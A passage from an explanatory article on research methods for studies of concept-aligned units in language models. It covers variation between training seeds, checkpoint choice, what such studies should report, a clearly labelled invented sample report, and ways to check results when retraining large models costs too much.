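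The researchers' explanation is that the bracket stage teaches models to retrieve information from earlier in a text. Seed 1 fits this explanation, but with seed 2 the benchmarks improved just as much while retrieval became slightly worse. The researchers therefore rely mainly on results from 12 combinations of three model sizes and four text mixtures. Retrieval improved in all 12, which would happen about once in 4,000 times if each result were an independent coin toss. BLiMP scores rose in nine, and under the same assumption nine or more would rise about 7% of the time. Together, single runs in many settings can support a claim about the direction of an effect, even if no one run could.

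The ± values in the study's main tables are standard deviations over six checkpoints from the second half of one run, so they do not measure variation between seeds. The researchers call a gain stable if it exceeds this standard deviation. The retrieval gain for seed 1 met that criterion (0.073 compared with 0.024) but did not recur with seed 2. On the benchmarks, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points across checkpoints and 0.1 points across seeds. The spread across checkpoints can therefore underestimate or overestimate the variation between runs.

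Averaging over checkpoints did help show that a result can depend on which checkpoint is used. In one 500-million-parameter configuration, BLiMP accuracy with the bracket stage was 2.9 points higher than without it at the last checkpoint, but 0.3 points lower on average over the six checkpoints. Analyses of units at a single checkpoint could also depend on that choice, so researchers should state how they chose the checkpoint.

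The researchers repeated the configuration with the largest benchmark gain among their 3-billion-parameter models, and the gain stayed nearly constant. This is good evidence for that configuration, because a result chosen for being the largest usually shrinks when repeated. The repeats do not show how much the smaller gains in other configurations would vary.

### What to report

A study of how training affects concept-aligned units should report the following:

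- The amount of distinct text and the number of tokens seen, because repeating text can affect a model differently from adding new text.
- Every hyperparameter setting the researchers tried, the number of runs for each, and the rule for choosing among them. Readers need these to allow for the advantage of picking the best of many attempts.
- What each seed changes, for instance the initial weights, the data order or the split of the probe's labelled data. Without this, readers can't tell whether the results apply to one trained model or to the training procedure.
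- The result of every run, including failures and outliers. An average BLiMP gain of 0.2 points does not reveal that one run in three lost accuracy. Individual results also let other researchers redo the analysis.
- The probe's settings and baselines, including its penalty, the layers it uses, the number of labelled examples, and its scores with shuffled labels and on an untrained network. These baselines help to distinguish a weak concept-aligned unit from the luckiest of thousands of useless ones.
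- The threshold for counting a unit as concept-aligned, with evidence that the researchers fixed it in advance, such as a dated plan. Otherwise they might choose, even unintentionally, the threshold that makes two settings look most different.
- An interval that names its source of variation. A checklist for authors reproduced in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) asks for this, for the method of calculation, and for whether the error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. With five runs and a standard deviation of 2 points, the same results could appear as ±2.0 (standard deviation), ±0.9 (standard error) or ±2.5 (95% interval).

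### A sample report

The study below is imaginary, and all its numbers are invented. It asks whether more distinct text improves the best unit for grammatical number.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Text | 100 million or 1 billion distinct tokens; 10 billion tokens seen in both cases |
| Hyperparameter search | Six learning rates at each size, two runs per rate; lowest average held-out loss wins; 0.001 won at both sizes |
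| Training runs | Five new runs per size; the seed changes the initial weights and the data order |
| Probe | Threshold on one feedforward unit from any layer, without a penalty; 2,000 sentences for choosing the unit and cut-off, 2,000 others for scoring |
| Baselines | Best unit in an untrained network: 60%; 95% of searches with shuffled labels: below 52% |
| Threshold for a concept-aligned unit | 75%, from a plan dated before training |
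| Best unit, 100 million tokens | 84%, 86%, 83%, 87%, 85% |
| Best unit, 1 billion tokens | 90%, 88%, 92%, 61%, 90% |
| Failures | Fourth run with 1 billion tokens: final loss 0.3 bits above the median for its size (limit in the plan: 0.1) |
| Full probe | Average of 97% at both sizes, without the failed run |
| Difference in the best unit | +5.0 points without the failed run (95% interval 2.4 to 7.6); −0.8 points with it (−16.9 to 15.3) |
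| Source of variation in the intervals | Training runs only; the test sentences stay the same |

The researchers could conclude that, among the runs that did not fail, ten times as much distinct text raised the best unit's accuracy by about 5 points. Since the full probe's average did not change, the concept probably became more concentrated in one unit. They should also report that one of the five runs with more text failed and had no concept-aligned unit. But they could not conclude from this that more text makes training less reliable, because a single chance failure among the ten runs would be equally likely to occur in either group.

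### When retraining costs too much

In the pre-pretraining study, training a 3-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens took about 1,136 GPU hours, and the bracket stage added 57. At that rate, the four extra runs for the seed comparison took about 4,700 hours. Together, the study's experiments at this size processed about 1.07 trillion tokens, the equivalent of 51 such runs. Training every configuration three times would have added more than 100,000 hours.

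Repeating a training run takes much less computation with a small model. The computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the text needs about a hundredth as much. With the computation for one large run, a researcher could train about 100 small models and vary the text, hyperparameters and seed together. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) takes this approach with image-recognition networks, which the researchers kept small so that they could vary the optimiser, batch size, learning rate and other settings over many seeds.

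Public collections such as PolyPythias require even less compute, because researchers only have to run the probes. However, the training text and hyperparameters are already fixed, so researchers can use PolyPythias, for example, to measure variation between seeds but not the effect of more text.

The main objection is that results from small models may not hold for large ones. On the text mixture that the pre-pretraining study repeated, the effect on BLiMP was +0.3 points at 500 million parameters, +1.6 at 1 billion and −0.3 at 3 billion. Extrapolating from the first two sizes would have led to expecting a gain at the third. But chance could explain much of the apparent reversal, because the first two values come from single runs and the third ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 over seeds.

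The benchmark gain was also smaller at 7 billion parameters, averaging 0.6 points compared with 1.3 at 3 billion in the study's longer runs. Size may not be the reason, since the larger model was trained on only about 11 tokens per parameter, compared with 33 for the smaller one. Variation between runs may also change with model size, as it did for the PolyPythias' predictions.

This objection is a good reason to train small models at several sizes, but not to rely on one large run alone. Small runs can show whether an effect recurs at each size and whether it grows or shrinks. A large run can then test the trend, as long as the researcher allows for chance in that run too. Suppose five small models have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a large model's score came from the same distribution, it would fall within

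2.78 × 2 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 6.1 points

of the small models' average 95% of the time. A large model that scores 4 points higher is therefore weak evidence of an effect of size.

Another option is to repeat only the beginning of a long run with different seeds. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a 254-million-parameter model once per condition on about 100 billion tokens, after an initial stage on logical derivations or other symbolic data. They list the single seed as a limitation. As a partial check, they trained each condition that had an initial stage with three seeds for 10 billion tokens and found that the pattern of similarity between a model's layers was nearly the same across seeds.

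This check covers only the first tenth of training, and Cheng and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly. Changing the seeds may also have varied the models less than usual, because most of each model's weights came from the initial stage and the initialisation seed could affect only the new input and output weights.

When researchers can't repeat a large run, they should limit their claims to the model they trained. They could write, "The one model we trained on 1 trillion tokens has a unit for grammatical gender. We did not test whether the unit would recur with another training seed." Writing "Training on 1 trillion tokens produces a unit for grammatical gender" would claim too much. They can still give an interval for the unit's accuracy, but should say that it reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test sentences. If they estimate between-run variation from smaller models,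 they should say they are assuming it is similar at the larger size.
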